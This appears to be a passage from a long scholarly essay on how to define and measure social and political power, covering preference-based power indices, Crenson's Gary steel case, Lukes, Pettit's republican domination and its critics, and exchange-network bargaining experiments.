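To see how much the right to propose matters, suppose that spending on some programme can be anywhere from 0 to 1 and is now 0. The Commission makes a single take-it-or-leave-it proposal and needs one more government's consent. Each wants spending as close as possible to its own ideal. The government's ideal is 0.3, so it will accept anything up to 0.6, which is no further from 0.3 than 0 is. The Commission's ideal is 0.8, so it proposes 0.6, and the government accepts.

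Bernard Steunenberg, Dieter Schmidtchen and Christian Koboldt proposed a *strategic power index* in 1999 for situations like this. They work out what rational players would do, measure how far the outcome is from each player's ideal, and average that distance over many possible sets of preferences. They then compare the result with the average distance for a *dummy*, an imaginary player with no say:

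strategic power = (dummy's average distance − player's average distance) / dummy's average distance

A player who always gets exactly what it wants scores 1, and one who does no better than the dummy scores 0. Averaging over preferences keeps the score from depending on any one set of them, much as Turner and colleagues average over rewards.

Napel and Widgrén object that the strategic index measures success rather than power. Luxembourg usually agreed with Belgium and the Netherlands, so before 1973 it would have scored well on the index even though its vote could not affect the outcome. In another of their examples, a boy leads a group of friends and proposes what they will do each afternoon. His little brother has no vote but often shares his tastes, so the brother scores higher on the index than the friends who vote. Averaging over different sets of preferences does not help in either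 case, because the agreement persists across them.

The objection holds, and it is Barry's distinction between luck and decisiveness again. When every voter decides by coin toss, success does rise with influence, because a voter's chance of being on the winning side is 1/2 plus half its Penrose-Banzhaf score. In 1958 that chance is about 0.66 for France and 0.5 for Luxembourg, whose success is entirely luck. Felsenthal and Machover prove that the strategic index equals the Penrose-Banzhaf measure multiplied by a constant if preferences are independent and symmetrically distributed. But their proof also assumes random proposals, so it leaves out strategic agenda-setting.

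Napel and Widgrén would instead ask how much the outcome moves when a player's ideal moves a little. If the government's ideal rises from 0.3 to 0.35, the Commission can propose 0.7 rather than 0.6, so the outcome moves twice as far as the ideal. If the Commission's ideal rises from 0.8 to 0.85, the outcome doesn't change. If the government's ideal is 0.5 instead, the Commission gets its ideal of 0.8, and only small changes in the Commission's ideal affect the outcome. Napel and Widgrén average such effects for an agenda setter who needs four votes out of five, assuming every ideal is equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 1. The agenda setter scores 0.625 and each voter 0.15.

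This measure separates power from success. The government whose ideal is 0.3 has the greatest possible effect on the outcome, but spending of 0.6 is no better for it than leaving spending at 0.

### Can't and won't

Braham and Holler (2005), in *The Impossibility of a Preference-Based Power Index*, reject both approaches. They argue that power is a *generic ability* to affect outcomes, so a measure of someone's power must leave out that person's preferences about using it. They conclude that power lies in the *game form*, which consists of the players, their available actions and the outcomes that follow, rather than in the *game*, which also includes the players' preferences.

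Their argument, which also appears as a chapter of Braham (2004), *Essays on Power, Freedom, and Success*, gives three reasons. First, not wanting to do something is different from being unable to do it. They imagine Robinson Crusoe with a laptop on which he can read *Treasure Island* or watch a Wagner opera. He hates Wagner and will never choose the opera, but he is able to. Second, we do not normally speak of an ability to *want* things. If a phobia makes an action impossible for someone, we should remove it from the list of available actions, which changes the game form. Third, a measure based on preferences commits the exercise fallacy. Congress can override a presidential veto even if the president never vetoes anything.

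Napel and Widgrén consider a committee in which *a* needs the support of either *b* or *c*. They argue that *b* and *c* are practically powerless, because *a* can offer one of them next to nothing and a rational player will accept. Braham and Holler think this confuses being unwilling to refuse an offer with being unable to refuse it.

Braham and Holler are right about Crusoe, and their argument explains why a power index can stay the same when the holder's aims change. But Crusoe is alone, whereas most of the problem in the Council is whether one player's power depends on *other* players' preferences. Braham and Holler set that question aside in a footnote.

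### The reply

Napel and Widgrén (2005) argue in *The Possibility of a Preference-Based Power Index* that the options a player can choose between depend on what the others will do, which depends on what they want. What the others do may also depend on what they expect the player to do, and so indirectly on the player's own preferences. Their example is Muammar Gaddafi, the ruler of Libya. How much his oil money could buy depended on what other governments thought he wanted to do with imported chemicals and machine parts.

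They also deny that there is a clear line between "can't" and "won't". One person avoids lifts because of claustrophobia, another because climbing stairs is good exercise, and a strong dislike can shade into a phobia. Some cases are therefore hard to classify, but this does not show that there is no difference between being unable to take the lift and being unwilling to. Their point about measurement is better. Saying that salt is soluble does not tell us how soluble it is, and to say how much power someone has, we must decide how much weight to give each situation in which they could use it. Napel and Widgrén give no weight to situations that rational players would never reach.

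They nevertheless concede that power concerns possible outcomes, not the satisfaction people get from them, and that one can leave out the holder's preferences where these hardly affect what others do, as in a general election. Braham and Holler (2005) published a rejoinder, *Power and Preferences Again*, in the same issue, but the dispute continued.

In 2011 Schmidtchen and Steunenberg defended the strategic index on different grounds. They argue that no definition of power is the true one, so we should choose whichever is useful for the question we are asking. They openly describe what they measure as the ability to be successful, and they ask why anyone should care what a player could do if doing it would be irrational. One answer is that the player may be replaced. A government that would never use its veto can lose an election to a party that would, and the new government will have the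 same veto.

### Preferences and reputations

The dispute seems easier to resolve if we separate the holder's preferences from everyone else's. Braham and Holler show that a government does not lose power just because it does not want to use it. Napel and Widgrén show that a government's power in actual circumstances, which Morriss calls ableness, depends on what other governments want. An index that ignores those governments' preferences has to assume something else about how they vote, such as that each one tosses a coin.

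The holder's own preferences can still matter, as with Abizadeh's factory owner, but strictly speaking other people respond to what they *believe* the holder wants. In Napel and Widgrén's examples, the players usually know one another's preferences, so these beliefs are correct.

Suppose the government in the spending example can bluff. Its real ideal is still 0.3, but it convinces the Commission that its ideal is 0.2. The Commission now expects the government to reject anything above 0.4, so it proposes 0.4 instead of 0.6. The government ends up much closer to what it wants, though only its reputation has changed, not its vote, its preferences or the Commission. A successor with identical aims might not inherit that reputation.

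## Power that is held but not used: the steel company in Gary and the kindly master

Someone with a strong enough reputation for power may not need to act. The political scientist Matthew Crenson, in *The Un-Politics of Air Pollution* (1971), argued that the U.S. Steel Corporation delayed clean-air rules in Gary, Indiana, for years while saying almost nothing about them. The philosopher Philip Pettit describes a slave master who is too kind ever to interfere with his slaves. Neither visibly uses any power, so anyone who thinks they have it must look for it in something other than their conduct.

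### Two steel cities

Crenson compared Gary with East Chicago, its neighbour on Lake Michigan, because the two had similar populations and equally dirty air. The *Encyclopedia of Chicago* lists northern Lake County, where both cities lie, among the most polluted districts of the metropolitan area in the 1960s. East Chicago passed an air pollution law in 1949, but Gary did not pass one until 1962.

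Crenson attributed much of the delay to U.S. Steel. The company had founded Gary in 1906, and the city's prosperity depended on it. East Chicago had several steel firms, none of which dominated the city in the same way. Activists in Gary could not get U.S. Steel to take a position. One recalled that its executives would agree the air was terrible and then do nothing either way, and he thought an open fight would have achieved more. Crenson concluded that the company influenced even the content of the 1962 law without openly taking part in the debate, because local leaders anticipated what it would accept.

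Crenson also used interviews with leaders in 51 American cities. Pollution was less likely to become a public issue where leaders thought industry was powerful. The wider sample helps because two cities can differ in many ways. Gary had a strong party organisation, and East Chicago did not when it passed its law. Crenson thought strong parties tended to neglect pollution, because clean air benefits everyone and party bosses prefer favours they can give to particular supporters. But the interviews also have a weakness, since leaders may have thought industry was powerful partly because nobody had managed to regulate it.

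According to *The Politics of Pollution in "The Region"* (2018), Carl Weigand, the acting chief of air pollution control in the nearby Hammond area, complained in 1969 that a company sometimes needed only to call a councilman and mention that it could move, and the rules would go unenforced. Dahl's measure could in principle be used to compare enforcement with and without such a call, but the steel company in Gary made no call.

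Suppose another steelmaker had bought the Gary mills in 1950 and kept the same payroll. On Crenson's account, if local leaders had feared the new owner as much, the law would have come just as late. If they had believed the new owner favoured clean air, they might have raised the issue at once, whatever the owner privately wanted. The company's power over the agenda therefore depended on what local leaders thought it wanted. The same is true of the power of Abizadeh's factory owner, whom the government expects to leave if taxes rise.

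### Three dimensions of power

Bachrach and Baratz had already described power of this kind in 1962. They held that people have power to the extent that they create or reinforce barriers to the public airing of policy conflicts. They may do so "consciously or unconsciously", as *Lukes on power* (2010) quotes them. In the Council of Ministers, the Commission controlled the agenda by choosing which proposal the governments voted on, whereas in Gary there was no proposal to vote on for years.

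The sociologist Steven Lukes built on this in *Power: A Radical View* (1974). He called winning an open conflict the first dimension of power, and keeping an issue off the agenda the second. He added a third, influencing people's desires and beliefs against their own interests so that they never form a grievance.

If a Gary resident hated the smoke but thought it useless to complain, a researcher could have discovered that grievance by asking, but a resident who took the smoke for a sign of good times had no grievance to report. At least some residents did mind it. The historian Andrew Hurley's book on Gary has separate chapters on middle-class, working-class and African American environmentalism, and one chapter title describes people tired of working in pollution and having it follow them home. Where such people kept quiet because they expected to lose, the company had the second kind of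 power over them rather than the third.

### What people would have wanted

In Hayward and Lukes (2012), *Nobody to Shoot?*, a written dialogue with the political scientist Clarissa Hayward, Lukes says that observers usually have to infer from a counterfactual that the third kind of power was at work. They must show that without the holder's power, people would have thought and acted differently, in accordance with their "real" interests.

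In discussing Gary, Lukes argued that people would rather not be poisoned, even if they never say so, provided that pollution control would not put them out of work. That condition matters a great deal because many families depended on the mills, and a steelworker who fully understood the harm from the smoke might still have decided to put up with it. In that case, the company would not have distorted what the worker wanted, though it might still have limited the worker's choices.

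This test depends on the interests of the people affected, not the goals of the holder. If U.S. Steel's directors were replaced by others who sincerely wanted clean air but were just as silent, and residents went on believing that smoke meant prosperity because of the company's position in the city, Lukes's test would give the same result. If the directors stayed but the residents were replaced by people who, after careful and independent thought, preferred the jobs to clean air, the company would no longer have the third kind of power under this test, even though it had the same mills, money and employees.

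Critics objected that nobody can observe real interests. Lukes recalls that they called the idea unempirical, paternalist or a disguised form of Marxism. If people say they are content and the researcher says they are not, it is hard to see what evidence could prove the researcher wrong. Lukes answered in 1974 that people's real interests are what they would choose under conditions of relative autonomy, especially independence from the holder's power. By that definition, East Chicago is indirect evidence of what Gary might have done without a single dominant employer. But East Chicago had powerful employers too, so it doesn't show what people would have wanted if nobody had influenced them.

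Lukes revised his account in the second edition of the book, in 2005. He accepted that he had defined power by its exercise when it is a capacity, the mistake Morriss calls the exercise fallacy. He also accepted that domination is only one kind of power over others, and that a person's interests can conflict. He no longer thought there was one definitive list of real interests, and held that what counts as a real interest depends partly on the investigator's purpose and framework.

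These revisions make the theory more plausible but the measurement less definite. Two researchers who rank health and employment differently can study the same city and disagree about whether the company has the third kind of power. A researcher can avoid some of this disagreement by naming one interest in advance, such as not breathing poisonous smoke, and measuring only the company's power over that interest. The choice of interest then has to come from outside the measure, as did the weights that Dahl needed for foreign and tax policy.

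### Power with nobody behind it

People in Gary could at least blame a company. The title of Lukes's dialogue with Hayward echoes John Steinbeck's *The Grapes of Wrath*, in which a tenant farmer wants to know whom to shoot for knocking down his house. The tractor driver takes orders from the bank, which takes orders from the East.

Hayward and Lukes disagree about whether there can be power when nobody controls the outcome. Their example is housing in older American cities, where poor and black residents have worse access to decent homes. People who could have acted otherwise cause part of this inequality, such as landlords who discriminate and officials who ignore problems they could fix. Lukes says that these people have power. But part of it results from many renters, buyers and lenders pursuing their own ends, none of whom could control the result. Lukes calls that part a structural constraint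 and does not count it as anyone's power.

Hayward thinks this distinction leaves out too much. People made the housing market and can change it, and it limits some people's freedom far more than others'. In *On power and responsibility* (2006), she proposes judging power relations by how far the people they affect can help reshape them. Applying this standard doesn't require finding a culprit. The French philosopher Michel Foucault moved further from the idea of a holder. In his view, nobody possesses power the way a senator possesses a vote. Power works through practices and norms, in prisons and schools for instance, and shapes what people take themselves to be.

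Lukes replies that one reason to look for power is to find out who is responsible. This includes political responsibility, which concerns who should change things in future as well as who deserves blame for the past. But he describes officials as powerful "to the extent that they fail to address remediable problems". Taken literally, this would mean that a conscientious official who fixed the housing problem had less power than a lazy predecessor with the same authority. Lukes can't intend that, because he also says that agents may have power they never exercise. It would be better to ask first whether an official *could* make a difference, and only then who is responsible for not having made it.

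Hayward is right that structural constraints can be as damaging as a landlord's prejudice. Bates (2010), in *Re-structuring Power*, finds both Hayward's and Lukes's accounts of structure inadequate, but Lukes's distinction has an advantage for comparing holders of power. Suppose we replaced every lender and buyer in a city and the same housing pattern came back. The constraint would be independent of everyone in the market, but we still would not know how much power any one of them had. A legislature could change the rules of the market, though it could not single out the most powerful participant for a special duty.

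Sometimes the person behind a constraint is also constrained. Pettit illustrates the power of husbands with Torvald in Henrik Ibsen's *A Doll's House*, who dotes on his wife, Nora. In a later article, Lukes compares him with the husband in Theodor Fontane's *Effi Briest*, who is just as fond of his wife, Effi, but punishes her for infidelity. The philosopher Lea Ypi reads this husband as subject to the social norm that demands the punishment. He has power over Effi, but may not be free to decide how to use it.

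### The master who never interferes

Pettit's theory belongs to *republicanism*, a tradition going back to ancient Rome that contrasts a free person with a slave. A slave with a lenient master may do much of what he wants, but only because the master lets him. In Pettit (2026), *Domination and Subordination*, one agent dominates another in a choice if the first has the power to interfere in it at will, or more or less at will. To interfere is to remove an option, replace it with a different one (usually by adding a penalty), misrepresent it, or credibly threaten to do any of these. Pettit is most concerned with this power over the *basic liberties*, which are important choices such as how to manage one's own affairs, whom to associate with and where to live.

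Pettit's modern example is an employer who can fire a worker for speaking out about the government but lets the worker speak freely at election time. In Pettit's terms, the worker has latitude but not liberty, because the employer still ultimately decides whether the worker can speak freely.

A power to interfere with someone is not domination if that person controls it. Simpson (2017), in *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom*, recounts Pettit's example of someone who wants to drink less and gives a friend the key to the drinks cabinet, asking the friend to return it only at 24 hours' notice. The friend who makes them wait is following their instructions, but a friend who kept the key out of spite, or even out of concern for their health, would dominate them.

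A master's good will therefore doesn't count as a control on his power. Lovett and Pettit (2019) explain in *Preserving Republican Freedom* that a kindly master's slave can act freely only as long as the master stays well disposed. Like the slave of a harsher master, he has every reason to keep his master in a good mood. Even a master with firm moral convictions could act against them. Only an external check, such as a law he can't ignore, would take away his power to decide whether the slave can act freely.

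Pettit agrees that people should worry more about a master who is more likely to turn hostile. But he thinks they also have a separate complaint about being in someone's power, which holds however unlikely that person is to use that power.

If a cruel heir inherits the slaves of a kindly master, the heir dominates them exactly as the master did. In this sense domination doesn't depend on the holder's goals, but it does depend on what the holder knows. Pettit says people who don't realise they have the means to interfere are not strictly able to interfere. An heir who has not yet heard about the inheritance therefore dominates nobody, even though the heir has full legal rights over the slaves and their position has not improved in any way they could rely on.

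The holder of power can also be an institution. Pettit's examples include a local council that can discriminate against residents of a particular district and a team of lifeguards with unlimited power to decide who is fit to swim. The council can make new plans as circumstances change, while the lifeguards follow a few prepared ones. Both can dominate because their members know what they are trying to do together and expect one another to do their part.

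### The village well

Simpson's objection starts from groups that have not organised themselves. Suppose a slave has three masters, none of whom can interfere alone, though any two could together. The first master is ready to interfere and the other two are kind. Simpson says that each of the kind masters clearly dominates the slave, since either could change their mind and join the first. Now suppose all three are kind. Two of them would have to change their minds instead of one, but the slave still depends on their goodwill and still has reason to flatter them. Since a single master's kindness does not make a slave free, it is hard to see why the kindness of three would.

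Simpson then describes a village in India where a Dalit, a member of the group once called "untouchable", draws water from a well that upper castes also use. Within living memory, people lynched Dalits for this. The man is strong and carries a knife, so he could fight off one attacker but not several. Every villager now rejects the caste system, and he draws water without thinking of danger. Yet only the villagers' moral beliefs protect him, and on Pettit's theory the good intentions of those who hold power are not enough.

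The same reasoning applies to almost anyone. Guards can overpower their king, and troops can overpower their general. The people around us could always harm us if enough of them decided to, so if that possibility counts as domination, nobody who lives among other people is free.

Pettit cannot easily reply that only organised groups have power, because his theory depends on an unorganised group having it. The state protects people from private masters but might then dominate them itself. Pettit relies on citizens to prevent this by being ready to resist a government that ignores them. But citizens as a whole have no procedure for forming a single will apart from the institutions of the state. Simpson concludes that if citizens have power over the state merely because they could act together, then neighbours have power over each individual for the same reason. If neighbours don't have this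 power, then citizens don't have it either, and the state dominates everyone.

He supports this with a case of Pettit's in which holidaymakers on a beach can form a human chain to save a swimmer. None of them can do it alone, but it would be strange to say, before they link arms, that they can't save the swimmer. Simpson proposes the *Can Do Together* test to detect such powers. We imagine that every member of a group wills to interfere by coordinating, hold everything else fixed as far as possible, and ask whether they succeed. If they do, they have the power.

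The philosopher Niko Kolodny makes a similar objection in *The Pecking Order* (2023). As Pettit reports it, Kolodny asks whether you would be encroached on if everyone else, including corporations and artificial persons, willed it. The answer seems to be yes. Kolodny concludes that our real complaint is about standing below another person in a social hierarchy. Simpson concludes instead that freedom has to depend partly on other people's virtue. He argues that social norms don't remove this dependence, because disapproval alone won't stop every thief or murderer, and any stronger penalty depends on someone deciding to impose it.

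### When a group can really act

Lovett and Pettit answer that Simpson's test assumes coordination, which is the hardest part. They imagine a woman who jogs through a park every evening. Any two of her neighbours could attack her successfully, but none could do it alone. Even if two neighbours want to attack her and would gladly cooperate, they may not know this about each other. They also need a plan that is obvious to both, such as where and when to meet. Asking around is risky, because in a healthy society the person they ask is likely to be appalled.

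Lovett and Pettit therefore distinguish a merely potential team from a *capable* one. The members of a capable team need not want to interfere, but if they came to want to, they would know this about one another and know how to proceed. Lovett and Pettit give the example of a black customer entering a café in the American South early in the twentieth century. The white customers all know that if one of them tells the newcomer to leave, the others will help. They dominate the newcomer even if none of them interferes.

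Citizens can be a capable team against their government for similar reasons. Courts, campaign groups and shared expectations give a protester reason to think that others will probably join in. Lovett and Pettit admit that these conditions may fail where a government intimidates its citizens or where citizens are indifferent. Where they do fail, the people could overthrow the government in Simpson's sense, but would not control it in Lovett and Pettit's sense.

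Pettit's 2026 paper restates the distinction. You are dominated when an existing agent can interfere with you, but not when it is merely possible that such an agent will come into being. This answers Kolodny's question about every other will, since most collections of people have no joint will to turn against anyone.

The answer works well for the jogger but less well for the three masters, who know one another and could agree on a plan in a single conversation. Lovett and Pettit concede that the slave may still have reason to fear them, but attribute this fear to the probability that the masters will form a capable team, not to an ability they already have. On this account, the masters dominate the slave only once they have had that conversation, even though he has the same reason to flatter them the day before it as the day after.

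### The neighbours' calculation

Ingham and Lovett (2019), in *Republican Freedom, Popular Control, and Collective Action*, use game theory to define when a group has a genuine ability. A group can frustrate someone's choice if two conditions hold. First, the person would give way if all the members took part. Second, the members would all take part if they all wanted that result enough. Simpson imagines the members already willing to coordinate, whereas Ingham and Lovett ask whether strong wishes would lead them to do so.

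As an invented example, suppose stopping the jogger is worth 5 to each of two neighbours, taking part lowers each one's payoff by 1, and they succeed only if both take part. The table gives the first neighbour's payoff and then the second's.

| | Second joins | Second stays home |
|---|---|---|
| **First joins** | 4, 4 | −1, 0 |
| **First stays home** | 0, −1 | 0, 0 |

Both people do best by joining if each expects the other to join, and by staying home if each expects the other to stay home. Either pair of expectations is self-fulfilling, so the same two people with the same wishes can have the ability or lack it, depending on what they expect of each other. If each expects the other to stay home, raising the value from 5 to 500 makes no difference, because joining alone achieves nothing.

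But this last result holds only if each neighbour is certain what the other will do. If the first thinks there is a probability *p* that the second will join, joining is worth 5*p* − 1 on average, so it is worthwhile when *p* is above 1/5. If the value is 500 instead of 5, any probability above 1/500 is enough. Real neighbours are seldom completely sure of each other, so a strong enough desire could often lead them to act.

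Ingham and Lovett deal with such extreme desires by calling some possible preferences *ignorable*. A preference is ignorable if making it *common knowledge* that a person lacks it would make no practical difference. (Something is common knowledge if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on.) A housemate might conceivably want to keep you indoors so badly that a long prison sentence would not deter them. If it became common knowledge that your housemate had no such desire, nobody would behave differently, so we can ignore the possibility. A slave owner may only have to cross a hot lawn to give an order. If it became common knowledge that he would never bother, the slave could stop flattering him. The possibility that he would bother is therefore not ignorable, so he dominates the slave even if he is kind.

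### Whether good will comes back in

The replies do exclude from the definition what the members of a group *actually and privately* want. The café customers dominate the newcomer whether or not any of them feels hostile that day. But the definition still depends on what the members expect of one another, and those expectations usually come from attitudes that people have shown in the past.

In Ingham and Lovett's village example, if every villager rejects caste and believes that all the others do too, a villager who privately changed his mind would expect no support and would do nothing. The villagers therefore lack the ability to stop the Dalit from using the well. If people commonly believe that villagers will enforce caste rules, the group does have that ability, even when the villagers at the well reject caste. The villagers' number and strength are the same in both cases, but their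 reputation for tolerance differs.

Under Ingham and Lovett's definition, a single master's reputation can matter in the same way, even though he needs nobody's support. They discuss a wife whose husband has a legal right to stop her from working. She is sure he would never use it, but employers are not, so they don't try to recruit her and she doesn't train for a career. If his good will became common knowledge, she and the employers would behave differently. His possible hostility is therefore not ignorable, so under the definition he dominates her.

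But suppose the husband's good will is already common knowledge. Learning of it would then change nothing, so his possible hostility would be ignorable. By the letter of the definition, he would no longer dominate his wife, even though his legal right was intact. This conflicts with the intuition that the subject of a benevolent master is unfree, which Ingham and Lovett say any republican theory must respect. They could reply that nobody is ever that certain about another person's future wishes. That is probably true, but the wife's freedom would then depend on other people's doubts about her husband rather than on his legal power alone.

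Pettit's own definition avoids this for a single holder, because it depends only on what the holder could knowingly do at will. Applying it to a group requires a separate account of when a group can do something at will, and the best account available relies on the members' beliefs about one another. So replacing a village known for tolerance with one known for bigotry may create domination, even though replacing a kind master with a cruel one leaves domination unchanged.

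The philosopher Dorothea Gädeke offers a way to rely less on such beliefs. According to Icardi's *Relations of Inferiority and Structural Domination* (2025), Gädeke counts a power to interfere as domination only if it rests on a lasting social structure. An armed mugger who happens to meet someone alone does not dominate the victim if passers-by would stop and punish him, but a man who attacks a woman in a society whose norms favour men may dominate her. On this view, random neighbours who could gang up on someone do not dominate that person, because they have no lasting advantage.

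Gädeke also describes *systemic* domination, in which norms disempower someone but no dominator can be identified, and Icardi welcomes this as a way to recognise injustices that Kolodny's account may miss. Kolodny (2025), in *Individualism, Systematic Domination, and Democratic Representation*, replies that it is hard to make sense of domination without a person, group or thing that dominates. People favoured by the norms may have no power over those disadvantaged by them. In one of his examples, drivers give lifts to white hitchhikers but not to black ones. The white hitchhikers are more likely to get where they are going, but they cannot make a driver refuse anyone a lift.

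## Bargaining experiments on networks: power as other people's dependence

A hitchhiker usually needs a driver more than the driver needs a hitchhiker. The sociologist Richard Emerson built a theory of power on such differences in need. In *Power-Dependence Relations* (1962), he objects to calling anyone powerful without saying over whom, since a person who dominates one neighbour may have to obey another. He treats power as a property of the relation between two parties, each a person or a group.

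### Two sources of dependence

Emerson defines A's power over B as the amount of resistance from B that A could overcome. His central principle is that this power equals B's dependence on A:

power of A over B = dependence of B on A

B depends more on A when B has a stronger desire for the things that A can provide or withhold, and less when B can easily get them elsewhere, taking into account what B would have to give up to do so. People who badly want to build a house depend heavily on a bank if no other bank will lend to them. Emerson gives no formula for combining these two factors and regards how they combine as a matter for observation. He also gives no general scale for measuring either one.

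B's power over A likewise equals A's dependence on B. Emerson calls A's power over B minus B's power over A A's *power advantage*, and he calls the average of the two dependences the *cohesion* of the relation. The power advantage may be zero both between two inseparable friends and between two casual acquaintances, but each friend can get the other to do far more than either acquaintance can.

He thinks unequal relations are unstable, because the stronger party tends to use the advantage and the weaker party then has a reason to escape it. Four changes would move the relation back towards balance:

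1. B comes to want less of what A provides.
2. B finds another source for it.
3. A comes to want more of what B provides.
4. A loses alternatives to B.

The third often happens through praise and status, which A may value highly and B can easily give. Workers bring about the fourth when they form a union, because the employer can no longer play one worker off against another.

A's demands may also come to bother B less. Emerson calls this *cost reduction* and distinguishes it from the other four because it makes the relation less painful but leaves B just as dependent when A makes a new demand. An example would be a steelworker in Gary who got used to the smoke but still needed the mill's wages.

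### Three people in a line

Emerson illustrates the theory with two children, A and B, who are each other's only playmates. A third child, C, moves into the neighbourhood and gets to know A but not B. B still has no other playmate, so B depends on A as much as before. But A now needs B less, so B's power over A falls. Emerson predicts that A will slowly come to dominate B, even if none of the children understands why.

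Suppose A can split 24 points with either B or C but can make only one deal per round, and B and C cannot deal with each other. A and B first agree on 12 points each. C gets nothing, so in the next round C offers A 13. B then offers 14, and the bidding can continue until A gets 23 points and the partner gets 1. According to Skvoretz and Zhang (1997), in *Actors' responses to outcomes in exchange networks*, leading theories of such bargaining assume that people who keep missing out on deals demand less and people who keep getting them demand more.

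A's advantage depends on the rules as well as the shape of the network. If A could deal with both neighbours in every round, B and C would have no reason to outbid each other. If B and C bargained as a single party, A would have nobody else to deal with, and an equal split between the two sides would give A 12 points and B and C 6 each. If B and C could also deal with each other, all three positions would be the same, and no agreement would be stable because the person left out could offer one of the other two more.

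Napel and Widgrén's committee of *a*, *b* and *c* has the same structure as this line, with *a* in the middle. They expected *b* and *c* to accept almost nothing, and researchers can test whether real people would.

### Assigning people to positions

Emerson and the sociologist Karen Cook began running such tests in the 1970s. *Social Exchange Networks* (Neuhofer, Reindl and Kittel, 2016) describes the design that became standard. Researchers randomly assign people to positions in a network, and each person keeps the same position throughout. Linked people send each other offers for dividing a fixed amount until they agree or run out of time. If they don't agree, neither gets anything.

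This comes close to a direct test of what happens when we replace the holder of a position. If people in one position earn more in group after group, the best bargainers are unlikely to have landed there by chance every time.

In Cook and Emerson's 1978 experiment, everyone had the same number of possible partners. In one version, all deals were worth the same. In the other, deals with the central person were worth more than deals among the rest. Neuhofer and colleagues report that the gap in earnings between the central person and the others became very small in the first version but persisted in the second. The central person therefore gained an advantage only when the others had poorer alternatives.

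In 1983, Cook, Emerson, Mary Gillmore and Toshio Yamagishi tested a network of five positions. They restricted what the players knew so that ideas about fair shares would affect the bargaining less. The important links form a line, numbered here from 1 to 5, and each person can make one deal per round. Every deal along this line includes either person 2 or person 4, so persons 1, 3 and 5 have to compete for them. Person 2 can always turn to person 1, who has nobody else, so person 3 has to match whatever person 1 offers. In the experiment, persons 2 and 4 did better than person 3, as Emerson's theory implies, although a measure of power based on centrality would have ranked person 3 highest.

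A much larger experiment lets us compare positions and people in the same data. In *A Behavioral Study of Bargaining in Social Networks*, Chakraborty, Judd and colleagues (2010) had 36 people play 54 one-minute games on a variety of networks, with $2 to divide on each link. The researchers moved everyone to a new random position for each game and varied how many deals a player could make. The table shows the average share of each deal that players in different positions received.

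| Difference between the positions | Stronger position | Weaker position |
|---|---|---|
| The player may make only one deal (stronger) or three (weaker) | 57% | 43% |
| The partners' other partners are well connected (stronger) or have nobody else to deal with (weaker) | 57% | 35% |
| The player may make one deal, and all four neighbours may make three (stronger) or only two of them may (weaker) | 68% | 57% |

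The second row is the most striking because players in both positions had the same number of partners, and those partners had equally many partners of their own. The two positions differed two steps away, among people with whom these players could not deal. An observer who looked only at a player and their immediate partners would have judged the positions equal.

The first row gives the share of each deal, not total income. A player who closes three deals at 43 percent earns $2.58, while a player who closes one at 57 percent earns $1.14. Players who could make several deals were weaker in each negotiation but could still end up richer. Which player had more power depends on whether we mean power over a partner or the power to make money.

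### How far theory overstates the advantage

Cook and Yamagishi later turned Emerson's principle into a precise prediction, *equi-dependence*: two people who make a deal should each gain the same amount over their best alternative. In the three-person line, A's best alternative is nearly the whole 24 points, since C would rather have 1 point than none. A should therefore get nearly everything.

Real bargainers reached less lopsided deals than the theory predicted. In the networks where everyone could make only one deal, the theory implied that at least 30 deals would give one side 98 percent or more, but Chakraborty and colleagues observed six. Willer and Emanuelson tested ten theories of this kind in 2008, and equi-dependence came ninth, according to Neuhofer and colleagues. The most accurate theory also accounted for how hard each side would resist a bad offer. So Emerson's principle identifies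 the stronger position well but, in this precise form, overestimates how much the person there will get.

One reason is that people turn down offers that would leave them better off. In 36 of the 54 games, time ran out while at least two linked players could still have made a deal. Players in the position of *b* and *c* therefore have more power in practice than Napel and Widgrén's reasoning suggests.

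The experiments also confirm that the same network can produce different results under different rules. In an earlier session, Chakraborty and colleagues let players deal with every partner, and 82 percent of deals were equal splits. When the researchers limited the number of deals, only a third were equal, and the average split was about 60 to 40.

Coalitions can remove an advantage too. In 1984, Cook and Gillmore allowed the two weaker people in a three-person network to combine against the stronger one. Neuhofer and colleagues report that the weaker two often did so, especially when the imbalance was severe, and that the coalition and the stronger person then divided the profits almost equally. The stronger person's power had depended on the other two acting separately.

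### What still varied with the people

Some of the results depended on who occupied a position. Chakraborty and colleagues found a correlation of 0.67 between people's average time to close a deal and their average share. Since everyone kept changing positions, luck in which positions they were assigned is unlikely to explain this. Waiting may have won better terms, or tough bargainers may have both demanded more and taken longer to agree. In either case, two people in the same position would not be equally good at using it.

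Concern for fairness probably mattered as well. The main evidence is that players with a large advantage rarely took nearly everything. The number of equal splits is weaker evidence, because two selfish players with equally good alternatives should also split the money equally.

Race, sex and social status may also affect bargaining. *Social Exchange and the Maintenance of Order in Status-Stratified Systems* discusses an experiment in which white men received much larger payoffs than the African-American women they negotiated with. The researchers were not looking for this difference. It counts against a purely positional theory only to the extent that the two sides had equally good alternatives.

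How much people use their power depends on how they exchange things, even when the network stays the same. In *negotiated* exchange, two people agree on terms. In *reciprocal* exchange, one does the other a favour without knowing whether the other will return it. *Power in negotiated and reciprocal exchange* (Molm, Peterson and Takahashi, 1999) predicted that people would use their power less in reciprocal exchange, and on average they did. A researcher who treated the final shares as a measure of power would therefore commit the exercise fallacy of equating power with its use.

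The experiments show less about what happens when a holder is replaced by someone with different *goals*. The researchers paid all the players according to what they earned, so nearly everyone wanted roughly the same thing. Suppose the middle person in the line cared so much about B that they would never deal with C. If B knew this, B would have no reason to raise the offer, even though C was available. As with Abizadeh's factory owner, the threat of going elsewhere works only on people who believe it. Something like this happened in experiments by Edward Lawler and Jeongkoo Yoon, which Neuhofer and colleagues describe. People who had dealt with each other successfully grew attached, and some stayed with their partner when a better alternative was available.

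### Organisations that need each other

Emerson intended his theory to cover groups, and he used it to explain why an office's power has limits. A university dean can make a lecturer hand in grades on time because the rest of the faculty would support the demand. If the dean ordered the lecturer to polish the dean's car, they would take the lecturer's side. A new dean would inherit the power to demand grades, but only while the faculty supported it. OpenAI's employees had similar power over the company's board in November 2023, because the company could not easily replace them.

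In *The External Control of Organizations* (1978), Jeffrey Pfeffer and Gerald Salancik applied the idea to relations between organisations. Their *resource dependence theory* explains much of what companies do as an attempt to manage their dependence on others for what they need. Hillman, Withers and Collins list the five responses to dependence that Pfeffer and Salancik proposed: mergers, joint ventures and similar partnerships, the choice of board members, political action, and changes of chief executive. A merger is the most drastic of these, because a company that buys its supplier no longer has to bargain with it.

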